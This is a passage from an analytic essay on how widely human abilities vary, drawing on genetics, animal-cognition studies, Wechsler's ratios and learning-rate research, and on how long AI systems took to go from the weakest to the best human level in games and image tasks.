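If mutation and selection are in balance, much of the genetic variation in intelligence should come from rare variants, since selection keeps harmful ones from becoming common. Hill and colleagues tested this in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence and personality* (2018), with data from about 20,000 people in Scottish families. Relatives share rare variants that standard genetic tests miss, so the researchers could estimate the combined effect of those variants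 without identifying them. In their models, the missed variants accounted for over half of the genetic variation in intelligence. This fits the prediction, but a variant can be rare without being harmful. Relatives also share homes and habits, and statistical models can only partly separate the effects of these from the effects of genes.

In *Ultra-rare disruptive and damaging mutations influence educational attainment in the general population* (2016), Ganna and colleagues found that people with very rare mutations that disrupt important genes had spent less time in education on average. The effect was stronger for genes that are highly active in the brain. But these mutations explained less of the variation in schooling than common variants did, and schooling is only a rough proxy for intelligence. Harmful mutations seem to lower ability among people without a diagnosed disease, but neither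 study shows that they cause most of the range of human intelligence.

### What the objection leaves standing

Grace rebuts an argument for a narrow range but doesn't offer one for a wide range. Mutational load makes differences between people unsurprising, but whether those differences are large compared with the distance to a chimpanzee depends on figures for mutation and selection that nobody has measured well enough. Her conclusion about speed is equally limited, since it gives the visitor to the yard no reason to think either that his car will soon go fast or that it won't.

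The similarity of brains would also matter more to an engineer who copied one. Someone who had reproduced a working human brain in software, neuron by neuron, would have the whole design from the start, like the owner of a broken rocket car, and might then find and fix the faults quickly. The objection is strongest when builders reach the lowest human level by some other method, because they then have no hidden design to restore.

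AI Impacts suggests two other kinds of evidence about people that could bear on AI. If human intelligence were rising quickly because evolution kept adding new structures to the brain, such improvements would seem easy to find. If people became much more intelligent whenever their brains used more energy for thinking, that would suggest a machine could gain a lot from more computing power. Either would be evidence about how minds improve, which comparing the parts of two existing brains can't provide.

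### Alexander's explanations and his doubts

Alexander wanted to reconcile Yudkowsky's drawing with the decades that chess programs took to cross the human range. He usually likes explanations based on mutational load. This one can explain why people differ, but he thinks it doesn't solve the central puzzle. He still finds it hard to believe that the difference between an average person and Einstein isn't tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and an average person. His reply assumes that one scale measures both gaps, so the dispute again depends on the choice of unit.

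Alexander next suggests that brains evolved for purposes very unlike chess. A brain does complicated calculations in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only the building game *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of *Minecraft* blocks. It does a couple of operations a second, on a computer capable of billions. Weak chess players may be running chess in this roundabout way, while strong ones may have found a way to use more of their brains' computing power. Some masters report simply seeing patterns on the board, and children who can multiply ten-digit numbers may have similar access.

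Yudkowsky says much the same about Einstein in the essay with the drawings. Human brains evolved to chase deer and argue over shares of the meat, and he thinks that doing physics with one is like building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. But this makes Hofstadter's objection more plausible. If doing physics means improvising with a brain that evolved for other things, two people with almost the same brain could differ enormously in how well they improvise.

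Alexander doubts this argument because of driving. Recognising objects and steering between them is about as close as modern life gets to what brains evolved to do. If the argument were right, people should be uniformly good at it, and a machine should quickly go from matching the worst driver to matching the best. But his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck between the two for a while. The example is weaker than it looks, because a driver also has to guess what a cyclist will do and know what a temporary road sign means.

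Perhaps machines don't really spend long at the human level. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person and never gets lost, but it handles ice and stray animals badly. Its average ability falls within the human range, although few of its separate abilities do. Chess programs were similarly uneven for years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People could still exploit the programs' weaknesses, and a person and a program together could beat either alone.

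Alexander accepts this as a partial explanation but is surprised that such lopsided averages fall within the human range so often. One of his readers replied that people stage contests only where both sides have a chance, so nobody pits a person against a computer at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. This selection would produce many apparent ties, but it doesn't explain why programs stayed within the human range at chess for decades after the contests began.

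Alexander thinks the explanation that fits best requires abandoning Yudkowsky's drawing. Humans may be so far above other animals that a person can fall a long way short of Einstein and still be well above any chimpanzee. Mutational load would then explain the people in between. To help readers imagine such a distance, he cites the physicist Stephen Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above the average.

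A figure of that size can come from the arithmetic of mutational load. If people carry 100 equally harmful variants on average, with a standard deviation of 10, someone with none would be ten standard deviations above average. If they carry 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, and someone with none would be a hundred standard deviations above average. This assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived. Breeders have taken some traits well outside their original range, but intelligence might reach some other limit long before every harmful variant was removed.

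Alexander admits that a human range as wide as the gap between a mouse and an average person feels like it "can't possibly be true". He also notes that if intelligence grows so easily once the basic design exists, improving chess programs and self-driving cars should not have taken so much work.

### Apes and children on the same tests

Most people in this dispute take for granted the gap between chimpanzees and people. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) measured part of that gap in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden food and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following a person's gestures to a reward and copying a demonstrated solution.

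| Group | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but on the social ones the children were right about twice as often as the apes. In the abstract, which MindBlog's *Social cognitive skills unique to humans* (2007) reprints, the researchers present this as evidence against the view that humans simply have more "general intelligence" than apes. They think humans evolved a special set of skills for learning from one another, and that these skills give access to the rest of a culture's knowledge.

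The study shows that the size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans depends on the task and the age, so a single mark for "chimp" on a line can't represent it. The result doesn't show that chimpanzees are close to the lowest adult human level. A child of two and a half has most of its mental growth still to come, and a chimpanzee that matches it on hidden-food tasks will not match it five years later. The testers were also human, which may have helped the children on tasks that involved reading a gesture.

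Cantlon and Piantadosi explain the social gap differently. In social learning, a pupil has to keep up with a demonstration, so a slow learner falls behind even if it understands people. In one experiment they describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-step solutions to a puzzle box by watching, but only children aged three and four copied a three-step solution. They also point to human advantages in simple learning and memory for objects, neither of which is social. If they are right, the even scores on the physical tasks reflect which tasks the test included.

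*The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* used scores from 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds on 15 such tasks to see which abilities go together. In both species, individuals who did well on one spatial task tended to do well on the others. The remaining abilities formed one group in chimpanzees and two in children. This is some evidence that the two species' minds are organised differently, which is a premise of the shared-design argument, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

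### Counting trials on the oddity problem

The number of trials a subject needs to learn a new task is a closer measure of learning rate than a test score is. In one set of counts that has circulated in online arguments about the range of human intelligence, monkeys reportedly needed 1,470 trials to learn an "oddity" task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best group of humans 138.

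In the simplest version, an experimenter puts out three objects, two of them identical, and hides food under the odd one. In a harder version, the two that belong together share a feature such as colour but differ in shape. The circulated counts probably come from a 1968 paper by Strong, Drash and Hedges. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) cites that paper as confirming, with rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, Irwin Bernstein's 1961 findings with the harder version.

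| Subjects | Circulated counts | Bernstein's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 | 940–2,060 |
| Apes | 1,310 | 530–640 |
| Children aged 4–6 | 760 | not tested |
| Best human group | 138 | not tested |

Apes learn faster than monkeys in both sets, but the size of the gap differs. Bernstein's slowest ape easily beat his fastest monkey, while chimpanzees were only 11 per cent ahead in the circulated counts. His apes even needed fewer trials than the children in the other set. That comparison is weak evidence, because the experimenters may have used different objects or required a different run of correct answers, but it does show that the exact counts can't support strong conclusions.

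Taken at face value, the circulated counts suggest a wide human range. The best humans needed 622 fewer trials than the children, who needed 710 fewer than the monkeys, so the two gaps are similar in absolute terms. In relative terms, the gap among humans is larger, since the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned less than twice as fast as the monkeys. But the argument about Einstein and the "village idiot" concerns adults, and the weakest humans in this comparison are children, whose gap from the best humans includes the effect of years of growing up.

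The choice of objects alone can change the number of trials needed more than the choice of species does. Thomas and Frost's four squirrel monkeys needed an average of 13 trials to solve a problem with cylinders that differed clearly in size, and 109 when the difference was smaller. These were easier problems that used the same three objects on every trial, so a monkey could succeed by remembering which object hid the food. To test whether an animal has grasped the idea of oddity, the experimenter has to use new objects each time. Noble and Thomas (1985) credit an experiment from the previous year with the first clear evidence that pigeons can grasp it too.

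Experience matters at least as much. With new objects on every trial, the squirrel monkeys needed 970 trials on average to master the simplest version. Three of them later attempted a harder version, and two mastered it in 200 and 280 trials, far fewer than the 760 reported for children. Those two were faster because they had spent months choosing the odd object out, not because they had become more intelligent than a five-year-old. Human subjects also arrive with practice, from sorting toys and naming shapes, and an experimenter can tell an adult the rule, which leaves hardly anything to learn.

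## How much people differ on measures that have a true zero

Height, reaction time, the number of trials someone needs to learn a task and the number of papers a scientist publishes all have a true zero. "Twice as much" has a meaning on these measures, so we can ask how far apart people are without first finding a unit of intelligence. David Wechsler, who later designed the best-known intelligence test for adults, asked this in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) about nearly every human measurement he could find data for.

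### Wechsler's ratios

Wechsler used about ninety studies, with samples of about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. For each capacity, he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every 1,000 and divided the larger measurement by the smaller. According to William Stephenson's review, also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*, Wechsler used this ratio because hardly any of the data followed a bell curve, so he didn't trust the standard deviation. He dropped one person in 1,000 at each end so that freak cases and recording errors wouldn't determine the result.

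Among 96,239 American soldiers, the 2nd shortest man in each 1,000 was 152.6 centimetres tall. The 2nd tallest was 1.28 times that height, or about 195 centimetres. Stephenson quotes ten more of these ratios for other measures.

| Measure | Ratio of 999th to 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Carbon dioxide breathed out per minute | 1.54 |
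| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning (a hard substitution test) | 3.81 |

People who cite Wechsler's book usually report its result as a range of two or three to one. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they think. Stephenson was struck by how small the ratios were, and noticed that they were larger for more complex abilities. Wechsler had once proposed that the largest possible ratio was 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. In the book he reported instead that the ratios cluster around 1.26, 1.59, 2.00 and 2.52, each 1.26 times the one before. Stephenson was less impressed by this search for a law, and suspected Wechsler of looking for perfection in his data.

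The entries for IQ and body temperature aren't true ratios, because neither IQ scores nor ordinary temperature scales have a true zero. If body temperature were measured from absolute zero, its ratio would drop from 1.04 to less than 1.01.

Wechsler's cut-offs also exclude the people the dispute is about. In a country of 300 million, leaving out one person in 1,000 at each end removes 300,000 people at the top, including Einstein and every world champion, and 300,000 at the bottom, including most people with severe intellectual disabilities. His ratios compare a very weak performer with a very strong one, so the full human range must be wider. The samples can narrow the measured range further, since armies, for example, turn away very short men. A study of 200 people is also too small to show where the 2nd person in 1,000 falls, so Wechsler must have estimated the ends of the range from the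 rest of the sample.

Stephenson thought Wechsler could have found much larger ratios if he had looked for them. University College London gave an intelligence test to some 400 applicants a year, and the scores at Wechsler's two cut-offs were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight to one. Stephenson added that testing a wider range of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds. He also thought a longer test would separate the brilliant from the slow even further. It would increase the difference in marks, but it need not change the ratio. If one person solves 200 questions an hour and another solves 25, the ratio of their scores is eight to one whether the test lasts two hours or ten.

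The format of the test matters more than its length. Each question in the London test had a time limit, and Stephenson says the weakest candidates rarely finished one in time. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds. A candidate who needs 50 seconds per question gets a full score, and one who needs 70 gets zero. The ratio of their scores is infinite, although their speeds differ by a factor of only 1.4. Stephenson accepted Wechsler's figures for physical capacities but expected much wider ranges for purely mental ones.

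### Reaction time and digit span

Two of the simplest mental measures give ratios close to Wechsler's. A healthy young adult typically takes about 250 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and the standard deviation between people is roughly 40 milliseconds. About 95 per cent of people therefore fall between 170 and 330 milliseconds, a ratio of just under two. Nobody can be ten times as fast as the average, because the signal takes time to travel from the eye to the brain and then to the finger. Illness and old age can slow people a great deal, so the range is wider in samples that include ill or elderly people.

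Digit span is the longest string of digits that a person can repeat after hearing it once. Adults who have never practised average about seven, and nearly all fall between five and nine, a ratio of 1.8. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained one student for more than 230 hours, and his span rose from seven digits to 79, about eleven times the untrained average. The student was a keen runner who learned to store groups of digits as race times. With letters he could still repeat only about six, so his general memory had hardly changed.

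### Papers, products and programs

People differ by larger ratios in how much finished work they produce. William Shockley, a physicist who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for eugenics, counted the publications of scientists at large American research laboratories. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some published at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that people's rates differ far less in simpler acts such as running a mile or speaking. The publication rates had a long upper tail, but their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve.

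Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities. A scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the journal's changes. If output depends on the product of all eight, a scientist who is 50 per cent better at each will produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

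| Advantage at each step | One step | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 25% | 1.25 times | 2.4 times | 6.0 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | 25.6 times |

The model also explains why the logarithms follow a bell curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many separate influences tends towards a bell curve.

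The range of output is wider when the abilities are correlated. Suppose a person one standard deviation above average (on the logarithmic scale) in any of the eight abilities is 1.2 times as good at it as the average person. If people who are good at one step are equally good at all of them, someone one standard deviation above average in output produces 4.3 times the average. If the abilities are unrelated, the figure is only 1.7 times, because few people are strong at every step. Teamwork also narrows the range, since a scientist who writes badly can find a co-author who writes well.

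Shockley's counts are also a poor guide to ability. A laboratory head may be listed as an author on papers that others wrote, and one discovery can be published as one paper or several. The figure of fifty also depends on the lowest count included, because a scientist who published nothing would make the ratio infinite.

In *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (1990), John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch pooled studies that had counted what workers produced in a wider set of jobs. They corrected for measurement error and for employers having already screened out weak applicants. The standard deviation of output was about 19 per cent of the average in routine jobs, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in complex ones. In a routine job, a worker one standard deviation above average therefore produces 1.5 times as much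 as a worker one standard deviation below average. The ratio is 1.9 in jobs of medium complexity and 2.8 in complex ones.

These ratios look modest because they compare roughly the 84th percentile with the 16th, and Wechsler's cut-offs are much further apart. The complex-job figures can't be extended that far, because on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 48 per cent of the average, anyone more than about 2.1 standard deviations below average would have negative output. Some people may have negative output, for instance if their mistakes take colleagues longer to fix than the work was worth, but then "twice as much" has no meaning even though the scale has a true zero.

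People often say that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the rest. One source of this claim is *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), by Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant. They gave twelve experienced programmers the same tasks, and the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug one program. But some worked at a terminal while others had to wait for their results, and some used a language much closer to the machine's own instructions, which takes longer to write.

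Lutz Prechelt examined a much larger collection of experiments in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999). He compared a typical programmer from the slowest quarter with a typical one from the fastest quarter. This is fairer than comparing the worst with the best, because that gap tends to grow with the size of the group. The slower programmer usually took two to three times as long, and rarely more than four. Prechelt's figures don't rule out a tenfold difference between extremes. They also measure only time on a set task, and a good programmer may save far more time by choosing a better task.

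### Barnett's distinction between competence and learning rate

Wechsler believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, and that this slight advantage produces a vast difference in output. Shockley's arithmetic shows how that could happen. But the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, objects that Wechsler treats "capacity" as a synonym for present ability. The capacity of a car's boot is how many suitcases it can hold, regardless of how many are in it now. Intelligence tests measure present ability, so we can't learn much about people's potential from Wechsler's figures.

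Barnett makes a similar distinction in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019). He argues that people differ a great deal in competence but much less in learning rate, and that the dispute over Yudkowsky's drawings confuses the two. He is sure that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could easily beat him, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett has hardly played. Barnett expects a much smaller gap between Carlsen and experts who have practised as much, which is the fairer comparison. He also says that people read and listen at similar speeds, and that those who try to go much faster remember less.

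Barnett credits the distinction to Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, who observed that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. The distinction also applies to machines. By Barnett's figures, the Go program AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to reach the competence of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. Equally competent players can therefore differ in learning rate by a factor of about 2,000.

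Barnett claims in one version of his argument that people with equal background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, and in another that most people could learn whatever the best can learn, if they really tried. Stephenson had similarly argued, in his review of Wechsler, that people with good intelligence and sound training could reach high levels in mathematics or medicine. Barnett borrows an example from Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy. Four centuries ago about 15 per cent of western Europeans could read, and an educated person might have guessed that only 20 or 30 per cent were capable of it, but nearly everyone can read now. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates of what people can learn, but it doesn't show that they would all learn calculus equally fast.

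Some people seem unable to learn calculus however hard they work. Barnett attributes this to "broken parts", following Grace's argument about damaged machines. He expects that people without such faults would learn at nearly the same rate, but concedes that almost everyone has some. This explanation makes his claim hard to refute, because any slow learner can be said to have a fault. It also changes the claim from how much people differ to how much they would differ if nothing had gone wrong.

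Chess offers a more direct test. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (2007), Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked Argentine players how long they had practised. Among those who became masters, the fastest had needed about 3,000 hours and the slowest about 23,600, nearly eight times as many. The players estimated their hours from memory, and an hour with a good coach teaches more than an hour of casual games. People who gave up before becoming masters aren't in the figures, and they may have been slower still. Wechsler's numbers don't support Barnett either, since the largest ratio Stephenson quotes, 3.81, is for a learning test.

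The best support for Barnett comes from a simple kind of learning that people do without noticing, such as getting faster at a repeated sequence of movements. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* describes four experiments that measured each person's learning rate several times to separate lasting differences from luck. Everyone learned, but nobody was consistently better at it than anyone else, although the same people did differ consistently in processing speed and working memory. The researchers acknowledge that their samples may have missed rare cases of exceptional talent or difficulty. The result may also not carry over to learning mathematics, which relies heavily on working memory.

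### Learning rates in teaching software

Teaching software can record every attempt a student makes at every skill, so researchers can measure learning rate on real school subjects. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students in 27 datasets. The students ranged from primary school to university and studied subjects including mathematics, science and languages.

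Their model estimates the chance of a correct answer from a straight line:

log-odds of success = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of success, so steps of equal size multiply the odds by the same factor, as they do with W points. Starting level and learning rate both vary between students and between skills. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) summarises what Koedinger's team found.

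| | Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles | Attempts needed to reach 80% accuracy at the two percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | about 20 percentage points | about 13 and 4 |
| Learning rate | about 1 percentage point per attempt | about 8 and 7 |

Koedinger's team concluded that gaps in achievement come mainly from differences in opportunities to learn. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern in university chemistry, where the middle half of the students started between 54 and 69 per cent correct and then improved at nearly the same rate.

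The gap in starting level, however, is a number of points, while the gap in learning rate is a number of points per attempt, so its effect grows with practice. If one student gains a point more than another on every attempt, the lead after twenty attempts is about twenty points, as large as the gap in starting level. Using the log-odds figures, matching the starting gap would take 46 attempts. Most students in these datasets practised each skill far fewer times than that, so their starting level mattered more. Over years of schooling, even a small difference in learning rate could matter a great deal.

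A small gap in points can also be a large ratio. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, calculates that students at the 75th percentile learned 1.5 times as fast as those at the 25th when measured in percentage points, and twice as fast in log-odds. The medians that Lee and colleagues quote give a smaller ratio, since a gap of 0.018 around a typical rate of 0.09 makes the faster student about 1.2 times as fast. But these figures cover only the middle half of students. When Lee and colleagues ran the original model, the standard deviation of the learning rate was typically 0.025. If learning rates follow a bell curve around 0.09, Wechsler's cut-offs fall at about 0.018 and 0.163, a ratio of nine to one. This rough calculation combines medians from different datasets, but the ratio is larger than any Stephenson quotes from Wechsler.

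Skycak, who has taught mathematics to both gifted and ordinary pupils, also objects that the model ignores whatever students learn before they start practising. Two students with the same background might hear the same explanation. One understands it almost at once, starts at 75 per cent and reaches 80 after three or four questions. The other starts at 55 per cent and needs 13 questions to reach 80. Most people would say the first student learned faster, but the model gives them nearly equal learning rates, 0.08 and 0.09, and treats the rest of the difference as prior knowledge.

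As evidence that this happens, Skycak describes a boy who prepared for an advanced calculus exam with about 400 problems and a weekly conversation, and got the top score of 5. Five pupils in Skycak's own accelerated class each worked through about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6. But the boy had a different background, having already discussed mathematics with Skycak every week for three years, and one exceptional case isn't enough to establish how much learning rates usually vary. The objection to the model doesn't depend on this example, though.

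Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali repeated the finding on a larger scale in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (2024). They used data from more than 15,000 students on six geometry topics in MATHia, a tutoring program made by the company they work for. Depending on the topic, the gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.006 to 0.118 log-odds per attempt. If the middle half is spread evenly around the average, students at the 75th percentile learned 1.04 to 1.3 times as fast as those at the 25th. The researchers warn that the model is new and that some of its other estimates were poor. They also predicted that learning rates would vary more in parts of the program where every student gets the same amount of practice.

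Lee and colleagues tested a similar idea on 26 of the 27 original datasets. Teaching software often moves students on once they have mastered a skill and gives extra practice to those who struggle, so the number of attempts at one skill can run from a handful to several hundred. In one dataset, the 16 per cent of practice sequences longer than ten attempts contained 80 per cent of the data. People tend to improve quickly at first and then level off. A straight line fitted to someone's first ten attempts is therefore steep, while one fitted to three hundred is nearly flat, and comparing the two confuses how fast people learn with how long they practised.

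To make the comparison fairer, the researchers kept only the first ten attempts at each skill and reran the same model on the 20 suitable datasets. The estimated spread in starting level barely changed, with a median change of −1.5 per cent. The estimated spread in learning rate rose in 18 of the 20, by a median of 118 per cent. The average learning rate rose by a median of only 18 per cent, so students also differed more in relative terms.

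Lee and colleagues also compared sequences of up to ten attempts with longer ones, in the nine datasets that had enough of both. In all nine, the spread in learning rate was larger among the short sequences, typically more than three times as large. In one set of high-school geometry data, the spread was 0.103 for short sequences and 0.014 for long ones.

These results undermine the claim that learning rates are known to be nearly equal, but they don't show that learning rates are very unequal. Lee and colleagues say that neither version of the model reveals the true spread. Percentage increases look large when the original figure is close to zero, and estimates from fewer attempts are less reliable. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line would help separate these explanations. The MATHia replication leaves the question open because it used the same model on the same kind of data.

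Even an accurate estimate would apply only to favourable conditions. Carnegie Mellon University's *the myth of the fast learner* points out that the software keeps students active and gives them immediate feedback. Students with only a textbook might differ more, because some would have to work out for themselves what the software explains.

### Why some ranges are narrow and others wide

Ranges tend to be narrow when biology limits a quantity at both ends. Healthy people barely differ in body temperature because the body keeps it close to 37 degrees Celsius, and large departures in either direction are dangerous. Nerves limit reaction time only at the fast end, so its range widens when a sample includes people who are ill. The range of digit span is narrow among people who have never practised it, but becomes wide when the sample includes anyone who has trained.

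Finished work usually varies widely between people because it requires several abilities at once and depends on years of training, which people have in very unequal amounts. Tests with a pass mark or a time limit can also turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in score. The ratio of the highest score to the lowest grows without limit as the lowest approaches zero, so it can depend more on who is included at the bottom than on how talented the top person is.

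Barnett is probably right that much of the range in competence comes from unequal practice. It is much less certain that people learn at nearly equal rates, except in simple unconscious learning. For school subjects, the evidence is compatible with small differences among typical students and large ones between the fastest and slowest. Even a gap of one percentage point per attempt can matter, because a student who learns at half the usual rate needs twice as much practice for every new skill.

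## How long machines have taken to get from the weakest to the best human level

Yudkowsky's drawing leads to a forecast of how long machines will take to cross the human range, which we can check on tasks where they have already overtaken people. This crossing time measures the range in years of development, so it needs no unit of intelligence. In 2020 AI Impacts published crossing times for several tasks. For each task, its researchers looked for the first machine to attempt it, the first to perform like a human beginner, and the first to match or beat the best human performance they could find.

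| Task | Start and end of the crossing | Years below the human range | Years inside it | Years above it by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner (1957) to above the best human rating (2006) | about 0 | 49 | 14 |
| Go | beginner (by 1987) to best player (2017) | under 19 | over 30 | 3 |
| Draughts | beginner (1956–61) to world champion (1994) | 5–10 | 33–38 | 13, until solved |
| StarCraft | new player (1998) to high professional (2018) | about 0 | 20 | unclear |
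| Labelling ImageNet photographs | untrained person (2012) to trained person (2015) | over 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | just below expert (1996) to expert (2016) | not measured | 20, for the top part only | not measured |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) finds that chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, from 1957 to 2006. The Bernstein program of 1957 was probably the first to play complete games, and the roboticist Hans Moravec placed it at about 800 Elo points. In 2006, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated a program called Rybka at 2902. The best human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later reached 2882.

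### What 2,000 rating points mean

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If a player rated A meets an opponent rated B, the player's expected score E per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A beginner rated 800 is 2,000 rating points below a champion rated 2800. Dividing by 400 gives 5, and 10 to the power of 5 is 100,000, so the beginner can expect 1/100,001 of a point per game, or about one win every 34 years at eight games a day.

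Nobody has played enough such games to check. The Elo system estimates large gaps from games among the players in between, assuming that the odds multiply at each step. Five steps of 400 Elo points separate the beginner from the champion, and at each step the stronger player scores ten times as many game points as the weaker. An Elo point therefore represents the same change in odds anywhere on the scale, as a W point does, and neither scale has a true zero. Luck also narrows the range of ratings. In backgammon, weak players sometimes beat strong ones because of the dice, which brings their ratings closer together.

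Chess programs have gone well past the best human players. The best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558, and Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score about two points in a hundred games against it. This estimate is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

The same arithmetic helps date the end point for Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, but three games are too few to show who is stronger. A version announced that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reasons that the October version was better than Ke Jie unless he would have won at least 89 per cent of his games against the May version. The starting date of 1987 is much less certain. Early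 Go programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings, and the date rests on informed guesses, some of them by someone who wrote a successful Go program.

### How the starting point sets the answer

Even for chess, the best-documented case, the crossing time can change by more than a decade depending on the dates chosen. Moravec gave no source for his 800-point program. Another graph, also unsourced, puts a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950, and starting there would make the crossing 56 years. Counting from Moravec's program to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 would make it 40 years, although winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov.

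Starting from an average player has a larger effect. AI Impacts quotes an average rating of 1500. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the strongest program on each year's Swedish list, beginning in 1984 with one rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor. It finds that programs passed the best humans in 2005, which is 21 years later and less than half of the 49 years. But the Swedish list covers programs for ordinary computers, and special-purpose machines were far ahead. One of them, Belle, had earned a US master's rating in 1983.

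The dates for draughts are even vaguer. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television in 1956, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes this as weak evidence that it played at least as well as a beginner. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former state champion, though he didn't win that title until four years later. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. Chinook took the title, but the match hadn't shown that it was the better player. In 2007 researchers showed how either side can force a draw from the opening position, which left little room for programs to improve.

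AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures progress across two versions of StarCraft, a war game played in real time. It starts with the original game in 1998 and ends in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional at StarCraft II. Korzekwa based the starting date on private conversations with people who build StarCraft programs. His table labels the end point "superhuman", but in the text he claims only a high professional level and says the comparison depends on how fast the program may give commands.

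Researchers compared programs that detect retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, only with specialists, so there is no low human level for comparison. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives the average specialist a sensitivity of 82 per cent (the share of diseased eyes detected) and a specificity of 95 per cent (the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared). The first program, in 1996, scored 88.4 and 83.5 per cent, so it missed fewer cases than the specialists but raised more than three times as many false alarms. A Google program reached 97.5 and 93.4 per cent in 2016. Johnson gives the crossing time as about ten years, but the two programs are twenty years apart.

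The best result on one set of images may not hold for products in use. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven programs on 311,604 images from American veterans. The programs' sensitivities ranged from 51 to 86 per cent, and most did no better than human graders.

ImageNet seems to show the fastest crossing, but the human range is based on very few people. A player sees a photograph and gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories it belongs to. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task and got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. A program passed that median in 2012 with 84.7 per cent. The upper end comes from one researcher who had learned many of the categories and got 94.9 per cent right, a score that a program beat in 2015. Nobody labels photographs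 competitively, so the best person in the world might have done much better. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, defines a beginner as someone with about twice the human error rate and a superhuman program as one with half that rate. By those definitions, the crossing ran from 2013 to 2017.

The time machines take to reach the best human level can be shorter if it is measured from well above the weakest. AI Impacts notes that programs took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best in 2011, and guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade. In limit poker, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the independent project puts the time from above-average to unbeatable play at 18 years, from 1997 to 2015.

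### Time spent below the human range

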